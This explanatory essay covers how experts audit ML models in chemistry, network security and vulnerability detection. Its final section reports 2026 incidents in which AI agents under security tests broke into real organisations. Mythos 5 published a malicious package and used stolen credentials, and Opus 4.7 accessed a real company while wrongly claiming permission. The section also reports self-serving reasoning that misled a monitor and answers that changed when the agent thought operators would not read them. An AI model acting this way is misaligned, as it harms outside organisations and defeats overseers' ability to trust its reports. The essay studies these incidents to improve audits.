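### Planting the rule in advance

When an attribution looks chemically wrong, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault. To separate these possibilities, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues made up the rules themselves in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018; journal version 2019). They defined 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", for when a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein, and labelled real molecules accordingly. They balanced the data so that every combination of the groups in a rule was equally common, then trained two kinds of network on each rule. Kovács and colleagues built on this method.

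The *attribution AUC* measures how well the scores pick out the right atoms. It is the chance that a randomly chosen atom from the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen atom outside it. One rule required a phenyl group, a benzene ring attached to the rest of the molecule. In the worked example, the six ring atoms score 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the two next-highest atoms score 0.03 and 0.02. Every ring atom outranks every other atom, so the attribution AUC is 1.0. The scores for the whole molecule must sum to 1, but the ring scores alone add up to 1.11, so some of the other atoms must have negative scores, which count against binding.

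Simple rules gave good results, but several combined rules did not:

| Planted rule | Model AUC (first network) | Attribution AUC (first network) | Attribution AUC (second network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

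McCloskey and colleagues edited atoms that had high scores but weren't part of the rule, to find out whether the low values came from the method or the model. The model gave one molecule that satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule a 0.97 probability of binding. A small edit left all three groups in place but lowered the probability to 0.20. They found at least one such molecule for every rule without a high attribution AUC. The models had learned something other than the planted rule, and the scores helped the researchers discover this. But one failure per rule doesn't show how common failures are, and the paper doesn't compare these edits with random ones.

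The team also tested a rule that a chemist might propose for a real protein, the β2 adrenergic receptor, which common asthma inhalers target. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. They relabelled a standard set of molecules by this rule and trained a network on them. The network reached a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution AUC of only 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Its attributions consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group, and it still predicted a 0.995 probability of binding for a molecule altered to break the rule. Because the labels followed the proposed rule exactly, the experiment doesn't show how molecules bind to the real receptor. It shows that this network couldn't learn the rule from this dataset. A chemist hoping to confirm the rule from a model trained on the same molecules would have had good reason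 to abandon that plan.

A chemist needs to check the edits. Deleting an atom can leave a molecule that breaks the rules of bonding, and the model's output might then change only because the input is chemically invalid. For this reason, McCloskey and colleagues call the human analyst's role key. They also warn that attribution scores don't capture how parts of a molecule act together. In the fluorine and carbonyl example, each group gets a score of ½, which doesn't show that neither has any effect without the other.

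Very basic chemistry is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, describes a molecule in which several atoms had identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This made no chemical sense, and it led the researchers to discover that the network's design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

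### Inside chemistry language models

More recent studies use sparse autoencoders and tests of individual network components to examine language models trained on SMILES text. Checking features is easier in chemistry than in medicine because a program can determine whether a molecule contains a carbonyl group, while radiologists may disagree about a shadow on an X-ray. Researchers write patterns such as the carbonyl group in SMARTS, a search language for molecular structures, and automatically match the model's features to them.

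In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to SMI-TED, an IBM model that compresses a molecule into 768 numbers and can rebuild it from them. For a carbon in a triple bond, the best autoencoder feature had an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.079 for the best single unit of the original network. The advantage is smaller for common groups. For alkyl carbon, which occurs in 88.3% of the molecules, the best feature scored 0.945 and the best unit 0.938, the same as always answering "yes". The team then set features to zero and had the model rebuild the molecule. In one example, suppressing a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl with a short carbon chain and preserved the core. This is evidence that the features influence the model's output as well as represent chemical groups, although the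 team illustrates it with only a few features.

Cohen and colleagues also found a feature that fires on three compounds from two structural families, all with recorded activity at opioid receptors, the targets of many painkillers. They suggest that the model represents more than shape. But two of the compounds are closely related, and with 6,144 features to search, at least one feature is likely to match some shared property by chance. A laboratory could test the idea by measuring opioid receptor activity in untested molecules on which the feature fires and in others, equally similar to the three compounds, on which it doesn't.

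Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, studied a small model that writes new molecules as text strings called SMILES. They looked for the components that keep these strings valid, focusing on attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. Removing one head involved in closing rings cut the share of valid molecules from nearly 100% to 25.4%, while removing a random head left it at 90.3% on average. They also trained a probe on the model's activations to predict how many more bonds an atom could form, and it was right 99% of the time. Pushing the activations in the direction corresponding to more available bonds made double and triple bonds more likely, as a chemist would expect, but rarely changed the model's final choice. The model therefore represents a basic rule of chemistry and uses it to some extent,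 though Varadi and colleagues regard their findings as primarily descriptive.

A study of MolFormer, which predicts molecular properties, gives more reason for caution. Ethanol can be written CCO or OCC, and a chemist would expect a model to treat both the same way. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting a molecule in an unusual order disturbed the model's features more than introducing errors that made the text invalid. Many features in the early layers track an atom's position in the text, which depends on how the molecule is written. Later layers contain more features for atoms in particular chemical surroundings.

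None of the three studies reports an independent panel of chemists or a new laboratory experiment. Some of the researchers work in chemistry or drug discovery, but they mostly relied on SMARTS patterns and existing databases. Varadi and colleagues explain that inspecting features by hand takes too long and requires extensive expertise. Automatic matching is a sensible way to save time when checking for functional groups, but it can find only patterns that someone has put in the library.

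Features are harder to interpret rigorously when they concern the body's response to a drug. Kenneth and colleagues trained a simple model on MolFormer's features to predict whether the gut absorbs a drug, then examined the three most influential features. Two responded to chlorine and fluorine, which make molecules more soluble in fat and so help absorption. The third responded to double-bonded oxygen, which makes molecules more soluble in water, and the researchers explain that absorption needs a balance of both. This explanation is true but could justify almost any feature. A better check would have medicinal chemists predict the direction of each feature's effect before seeing it. Kenneth and colleagues acknowledge that chemistry lacks an agreed reference list of concepts for such work and call some of their interpretations preliminary. They have published a viewer, InterMol, where other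 chemists can examine the features and suggest corrections.

Another approach is to make chemical steps part of a model's output. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) trains models to write out how electrons move in a reaction, and proposes using them to check whether other models' predictions are physically plausible. Such a check could catch impossible products, but, like GPT-4V's reasons in the skin experiments, the written mechanism wouldn't show how the other model reached its answer. In *Emergent Steering Beyond Endpoint Alignment in Chemical Reaction Models*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) study the model's own computation and don't claim that it follows the chemical mechanism. Their method splits the change in a model's activations into a part that points towards the encoded right answer and a remainder. When the model worked backwards from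 a product to its starting materials, the remainder alone gave 63.0% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the full change and only 10% for the part pointing towards the answer. Changing the remainder also changed which bonds the model made or broke, and chemists could inspect those changes. The split requires the recorded answer, so it works only for auditing known reactions.

### When the textbook may be the wrong standard

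Textbook mechanisms cover only what chemists have worked out so far, so an auditor who rejected every unfamiliar reason might discard a real regularity that nobody has yet described. For example, *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes how researchers measured the antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells of 39,312 compounds, used neural networks to make predictions for more than 12 million others, and extracted the substructures behind promising predictions. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* attributes this work to Wong and colleagues and reports that it led to a new structural class of antibiotics that worked in infected mice. Because the class was new, an auditor could not have found it in a textbook as a reason to expect activity.

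The mouse experiments show that the compounds work. They are weaker evidence that the extracted substructures match what the networks computed, since even a rough approximation of that computation might have led to the same compounds. But for someone looking for a drug, the laboratory result matters more.

Physical measurements can also support a model's reason that chemists don't recognize, before anyone makes a new molecule. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* found that the atoms highlighted by four attribution methods tended to be in direct contact with the protein. This check works even if chemists have never described the model's rule.

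However, a model can learn a real regularity that has nothing to do with how molecules behave. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) describes a model trained to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule, using only its structure. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time, because research groups have favourite structures and proteins. A second model used only these guesses and the name of a protein to predict whether the molecule was active. It reached an AUC of 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that had the molecule's structure.

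This shows that good performance on this data is weak evidence that a model has learned chemistry. It doesn't prove that the structure-based model relied on authorship, because the guesses were themselves based on structure, and Blevins and Quigley found that they still contained much of the structural information. They recommend putting all of each author's molecules in either the training set or the test set. *Clever Materials* (2026) looks for similar shortcuts in predictions about materials such as batteries and solar cells, and argues that researchers seldom test rival explanations of a model's success.

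The objection therefore rules out using the textbook as a final verdict, but auditors can still use it to design tests. In the Friedel–Crafts case, the auditors rejected the model because its prediction didn't change when they changed the group that controls the outcome, not because its scores looked odd. "Usually para" is a valid regularity in patents, but it doesn't help a chemist plan a reaction on a ring that directs the reaction to the meta position.

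A reason that chemists don't recognise needs to be tested on molecules for which it predicts a different result from both textbook chemistry and any suspected shortcut. If the suspected shortcut is recognising a research group's style, chemists elsewhere could make molecules that have the proposed active substructure but don't otherwise resemble that group's work, along with close relatives that lack it. An interpretability specialist can choose the pairs for which the model's predictions differ most, and a synthetic chemist can rule out those that nobody could make. Measuring the activity of the remaining pairs then gives evidence for or against the proposed reason, whether or not it is in a textbook.

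## Security detectors that learn quirks of their training data

Attackers change their methods, sometimes after a detector has caught them, whereas a chemical such as fluorobenzene reacts the same way from year to year. Machine learning detectors flag malware (harmful software), intrusions in network traffic and vulnerable code. Developers usually test a detector on samples held back from the collection they trained it on. Any shortcut in that collection is in the test samples too, so the detector can score well without having learned anything about attacks.

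Such shortcuts are common because realistic data are scarce. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) points out that network traffic reveals private communications and commercial details. Companies therefore rarely share it, and many public datasets come from small test networks or staged attacks. If researchers launch every attack from one machine, a detector can learn that machine's address. Malware collections have a similar problem when the harmless apps come from one app store and the harmful ones from another.

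### Common errors in published detectors

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, training or tuning drew on information that a deployed detector wouldn't have, such as malware that appeared later. More than half relied on laboratory tests alone, and more than half neglected attackers who might target the detector itself. The reviewers found clear shortcuts in 20%, but couldn't always tell whether a model used them, because some papers made no attempt to explain the models' decisions.

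The papers discussed only 22% of these errors. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 49 of 135 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings. These counts don't measure how much the errors inflate results, so the team also rebuilt several systems.

DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, caught 96.4% of the malware when 10,000 harmless apps came from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones came from Chinese app stores. It caught 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Some of the drop may also be because malware that gets into Google's store is better disguised. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven apps were harmless.

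Kitsune uses a set of neural networks to look for unusual network traffic. Its test recording included an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a simple rule that flags any ten-second window with an unusual number of packets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Real attacks would rarely be so easy to spot. An auditor can run this kind of comparison in an afternoon, without interpretability tools.

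### Fitting a tree to a detector

The simple rule exposed a flawed recording, but it couldn't show what Kitsune's networks relied on. Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee to investigate that. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, to imitate the detector. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model that people read in place of one they can't. Trustee needs only the detector's answers and a dataset, not its activations. It works as follows:

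1. Run the detector on its training data and record its answers.
2. Draw a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and train a tree to predict the detector's answers, whether or not they are correct.
3. Find cases where the tree and the detector disagree, add them to the data with the detector's answers, and train another tree on a new sample. Do this about 50 times.
4. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest match to the detector. Prune it to the *k* branches that handle the most samples, starting with *k* = 10.
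5. Repeat the whole process about ten times and keep the tree that agrees most with the others.

For a detector that sorts traffic into classes, fidelity is the tree's F1 score measured against the detector's answers instead of the true labels. Someone who knows network protocols then reads the tree and looks for tests that make no sense as ways to spot an attack.

One of the models they examined was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It read the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's decision tree had only three checks, each on one byte, and matched every decision the network made on the test set. The first check was whether byte 49 was 17 or less.

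That question separates two file formats and has nothing to do with encryption, but recognizing this requires knowing how software records network traffic. Each sample begins with 40 bytes of file metadata. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, containing the hardware addresses of two machines. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header and go straight to the internet protocol header. Byte 49 is therefore part of a hardware address in most non-VPN samples, while in most VPN samples it identifies the transport protocol (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP).

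Jacobs and colleagues then edited the VPN samples, giving bytes 43, 47 and 49 values like those in non-VPN traffic. If the network had followed the tree's three questions, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. Its performance didn't change until they altered more of the header:

| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
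| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network did about as well as chance when the first 128 bytes were altered. This is good evidence that it depended on the headers, although the altered samples were unnatural, which could have lowered the score by itself. Saving both kinds of traffic in the same format and retraining the network would be a cleaner correction, but the paper does not report trying this.

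### What the tree leaves out

The tree agreed with the network on every test sample but was a poor guide to what the network depended on. Several cues in the recorded traffic supported the same classification, and a tree can match the network by using only one of them. Fidelity measures only whether two models agree on a particular dataset, so the auditor still has to change the input to test which cues influence the network.

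A detector for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory, shows the same gap. The pruned tree identified every Heartbleed sample by the size of the server's largest response. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the original tool but closed the connection after each leak, unlike in the original recording. The responses were about as large as before, so the tree's rule should still have caught the attacks, but the detector missed all 1,000 and its F1 score fell from 1.0 to 0.

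Pruning leaves out more, since the full Heartbleed tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, and Jacobs and colleagues interpreted a version with only three branches. The result also varies between runs. When they ran Trustee 50 times without its last step, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

The paper sets no minimum fidelity, though its seven case studies reached 0.99 or 1.00. Even fidelity that high can mean little when an attack is rare. The Heartbleed test data contained as few as 3 samples of that attack and as many as 680,000 of another. A tree could disagree with the detector on all three and still match it on more than 99.999% of samples. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the training data before fitting the tree to address this. An auditor should also ask for the fidelity on each type of attack separately, and on altered traffic as well as the original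 recording. A tree with low overall fidelity can still be useful, because a single branch may cover most samples of one attack and suggest a shortcut worth testing. An auditor can reject a detector over one confirmed shortcut, but shouldn't conclude that a detector is sound because the tree reveals none.

Removing a known shortcut may not repair a detector either. Another detector, nPrintML, had an F1 of 0.999, and the tree's top splits used the time-to-live field, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Operating systems start this counter at different values. Most of the attacks came from one Linux machine outside the network, while the harmless traffic came from inside it. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and then other prominent ones, retraining the detector as they went. With only the optional settings of the TCP header left, its F1 was still 0.990.

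They also tested the original nPrintML detector on about 4,000 traffic flows from a university campus. Its average F1 was 0.28, and it caught none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, which aim to overwhelm a server. The campus labels came from another intrusion detection system and may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain why the detector missed every denial-of-service attempt.

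Cleaning the data worked better for two systems that identify who wrote a program. The systems had learned to recognise unused code that programmers copied from one competition entry to the next. When Arp and colleagues removed this code from the test programs, accuracy fell by 48%. After retraining on programs without the unused code, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level.

### What security practitioners want from explanations

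Jacobs and colleagues interpreted the trees on their own and called for user studies with network operators and security experts. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts who respond to alerts, team leaders and people who build the tools. The practitioners' biggest complaint about machine learning was false alarms. They also found its output hard to reason about, but they didn't always find hand-written rules easier, especially rules written by someone else.

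Most of the 18 practitioners expected explanations to help. Fifteen were positive about highlighted features, 16 about similar past examples, 14 about a confidence score and 16 about the history of the file or address in question. Two thought none of these would meet their needs. The practitioners were mostly judging examples that the interviewers described, and only three had seen highlighted features in their own tools, so the study can't show whether explanations improve decisions.

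Ten participants wanted to use explanations to check whether a model was working correctly, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Understanding the attack matters more to an analyst with a live alert. Participants asked who was attacking, whether the attack had happened before and which addresses or ports to block. A surrogate tree provides none of this information, so it is more useful for an audit than for an analyst's daily work. Some participants were wary of more specific advice because a wrong instruction could make an incident worse. One worried that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

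Another participant described something close to a joint audit, in which a domain expert and a machine learning expert look at the highlighted features together. The domain expert can object that "your network is learning this, but it should not", and the two can discuss which features would be better.

### Language models that look for vulnerable code

Auditors can test a vulnerability detector on code from before and after developers fixed a flaw. The two versions are nearly identical, but a sound detector should flag only the vulnerable one. Its answer also shouldn't change when someone renames a variable or adds a comment.

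Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, applied both checks to five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, and others on vulnerable functions and their patches. After training on unrelated functions, a model called Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 23% of unrelated safe functions but 94% of patched ones. Huang and colleagues also trained copies to write out their reasoning before answering:

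| Training of Qwen3-8B | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Unrelated functions, with reasoning | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Patched functions | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Patched functions, with reasoning | 49.3% | 43.0% |

Reasoning reduced false alarms, but mainly because the model flagged less code, whether vulnerable or fixed. The two columns never differ by more than 10 percentage points, so the model could barely distinguish a flaw from its fix. F1 can be high despite this weakness. The copy in the first row had an F1 of 72.7% on these pairs, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored about 72%.

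In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that language models trained to find vulnerabilities rely on simple properties of the code. They trained a classifier on 23 basic measurements of each function, such as its number of loops, without showing it the code. Its F1 score was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five language models trained for the task and 4.4% for random guessing. When the researchers changed the measurements, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount, which is stronger evidence than the similar scores.

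Part of the problem is the task itself. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers on the team spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three popular datasets. Only 39% to 65% of the labels were right, depending on the dataset. Many of the mislabelled functions had changed during a security fix for other reasons, such as to pass along an extra value that the real repair needed. In all 151 functions with real flaws, the flaw depended on something outside the function. One function divides by a number that the calling code supplies, so it crashes only if some caller can supply zero.

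In such cases the input doesn't contain the answer, and a detector's activations wouldn't reveal that. The finding also makes the results for patched code harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues drew some of their pairs from one of the datasets that Risse and colleagues examined. Some of the "vulnerable" functions therefore probably never had a flaw, and no detector could distinguish the two functions in such a pair for the right reason.

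The old faults persist in research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, including Arp, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine errors, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors the reviewers found. Test data had leaked, or probably leaked, into training in 65% of the papers. In a separate experiment, leaking a fifth of the test data raised a detector's F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. The reviewers also found definite, partial or likely shortcuts in 31% of the papers, though most of these were only likely. Researchers still use the Devign dataset, although Risse and colleagues found that only 47% of its "vulnerable" labels were right. For example, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) trains a small language model on Devign to study how to remove shortcuts.

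Most of this evidence concerns models that judge one function at a time, and the largest failures on patched code come from small models. An AI agent that can open the calling code and run the program has context that those models lacked. It can also try to trigger a suspected flaw. If the program crashes and a security analyst can reproduce the crash, that is evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone labeled the code.

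## What hacking AI agents did and what they believed

An agent that can run programs to test for flaws can also break into systems unrelated to its task. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during security tests. Investigators then had to work out what the agents did, what they said they believed, and whether their internals were consistent with those statements.

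Auditors need to establish separately what an agent did and what it believed, because the same action can support opposite findings. Suppose an agent publishes malicious software. If it had good reason to think its environment was simulated, the main fault lies with the people who built the test. If it had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, the model is unsafe to leave unsupervised.

Security specialists can establish what an agent did by comparing its commands with network logs and with the records of the organisations it reached. The agent's stated beliefs are mostly in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers. Anyone can read that text, but judging whether its reasons are good takes security knowledge. Interpretability specialists are needed to look for mismatches between the text and the model's internal state, and they need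 access to the model's activations to do this.

### Anthropic's July account

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside company that carried out the review with Anthropic.

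Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model couldn't reach its assigned target, looked for alternatives online and compromised another company's application.

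Anthropic's explanation relied on what the models had written. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

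In its July account, Anthropic criticised Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to, whatever the model believed. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped, but cautioned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

### The connection neither partner knew about

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines in the test environment did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and writes that neither company knew about the open connection until the July review.

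This was a failure of collaboration. The people who wrote the prompts knew what the prompts said about the environment, and the people who ran the environment could have found out what it allowed, but nobody compared the two. A security engineer could have tested the connection from inside the environment in minutes. Anthropic says that both companies could also have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped. There was time for live monitoring, since each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

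Such tests can also go wrong without an accidental connection. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found their own way out, whereas AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. Martin thinks the cases had a lack of monitoring in common.

The false prompt also made some of the evidence about the models unreliable. A person assured that a training exercise was offline would be slow to conclude otherwise, and these exercises often include realistic details. Nobody can say exactly how much of Claude's mistake came from its own reasoning and how much from Anthropic's assurance. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

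As of September, Anthropic was also unsure whether publishing a package was an intended solution to the exercise, though it thought this plausible. The exercise's designers at Irregular should be able to answer this, which would help establish how far Mythos 5 had strayed from its task.

### The same evidence without its context

On September 9, Anthropic published a second assessment and withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. The assessment identifies two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm).

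By then the number of incidents had risen to four. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outside system, but the July search missed it. Anthropic found the case while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so preparing for an outside investigation had already improved the internal one. Anthropic considers this case less worrying, partly because the model tried to abandon the task but was prevented by another configuration error.

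The most striking test in the assessment concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received from its tools during the incident and showed each one, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly called incoming evidence real in only three cases, or 1%. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address the question. (Three cases come to 1% only in a set of about 300 actions, so the comparison seems to cover just part of a run of nearly 1,900.)

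This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it overstates the bias. The copies were asked directly, while the original model commented only when it chose to. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Given these differences, some of the gap between 79% and 1% would be reasonable even for a careful investigator.

How much the signs should have changed an agent's belief that it was in a simulation depends on how informative they were. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it more likely than a simulation. On those assumptions, an agent given that prompt could reasonably mistake the real internet for a simulation for the first few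 steps, but not for many hours. However, a good simulation deliberately reproduces many of these signs, and a sign that is equally likely in both settings doesn't change the odds.

Security knowledge is needed to tell strong signs that a system is real from weak ones. A working web page is easy to imitate, but a website certificate signed by a genuine authority is much harder to fake because the builders of a simulation wouldn't have the authority's private key. Anthropic had copies of the model rate the outputs, which is the right way to find out what the model could recognise. Security specialists would have to rate the same outputs, once with the prompt and once without, to establish what the model should have concluded.

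Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the package went online. It rose to about 40% later in the run, after software had condensed the transcript to save space. Whether the systems were real had not changed, which supports the view that the model's own accumulated text was shaping its answers.

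Those answers also changed with the audience and with follow-up questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief, and an auditor who asked only once wouldn't have found this out.

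An agent's written reasoning can also sway reviewers. An AI monitor that Anthropic ran over the Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1% of the actions with the chain of thought included and about 50% with it removed. In an incident review, a security analyst could first judge the actions without the agent's reasons and then read them. The skin-cancer audit blinded the dermatologists to the classifier's answer for a similar reason.

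### Re-running the models with altered evidence

Resampling tests which parts of a transcript influence a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's version, it works like this:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before a decision.
2. Edit what the model sees there, for example by adding a sign that the target is real.
3. Run the model from that point many times, with another AI model simulating the responses of the outside systems if the test covers several steps.
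4. Count how often it takes the action in question, and compare the count with runs from the unedited transcript.

This method works like a counterfactual image, except that the investigators change a line of text instead of a mole. It also doesn't depend on the model giving an accurate account of its own reasons.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
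| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Attempts to publish the package by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Contact with the real company's systems went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Contact fell from 69% to 23%, nearly all of it read-only |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictional | The model stopped in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
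| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | The model stopped in 100% of runs |

The first row is the main evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, the added signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Its statements about whether the target was real therefore don't explain its actions, at least when the evidence was inconclusive.

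The second row rules out the simplest version of that charge, that the model was indifferent to whether its victims were real. Given the plain statement, Mythos 5 gave up the original route every time, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It seems to have needed something close to proof before it would stop, when even a modest chance of harming strangers should have been enough.

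Anthropic suspected that the model also kept going partly out of momentum. A reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An instruction given at the start of a task that runs to hundreds of actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

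Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real in 89% of its answers to a direct question, but in 75% of answers it also claimed to have permission to access the system, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request, agree in writing beforehand on which systems they may touch. A penetration tester would therefore have asked about authorisation at once, whereas an investigator concerned only with whether the model could tell real from simulated might have tested the wrong belief.

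The single transcript that ended well in the July account was poor evidence that newer models behave better. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

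Anthropic added an instruction telling the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this instruction, the model quit in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that the design of the exercise contributed to the harm, alongside the model's reasoning.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. Each run starts from a transcript in which the model is already partway towards an attack, so the model may continue for that reason alone. Simulated responses may not match what real systems would have sent back. Inserting text can also affect the model's behaviour regardless of what the text says. When Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model stopped in 14% of runs, compared with 5.5% without one. AI graders did the counting, and Anthropic trusts them more for comparisons between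 conditions than for absolute rates.

### What the activations added

Anthropic examined the models' internals with two tools. A sparse autoencoder turns activations into a list of features, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations at a chosen point in the transcript into a paragraph of ordinary language, so the specialist doesn't have to label features separately. But the paragraph can contain confabulations, which are fluent claims that the activations don't support.

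The template lens, or T-lens, is cruder. For a word w, it averages the activations that come just before w in a large body of text. It then measures how closely a new activation a resembles that average:

score(a, w) = similarity(a, μ_w), where μ_w is the average activation before w

A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state like the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if it then writes something else. The output is one number per word, so it doesn't show what the "perhaps" would be about.

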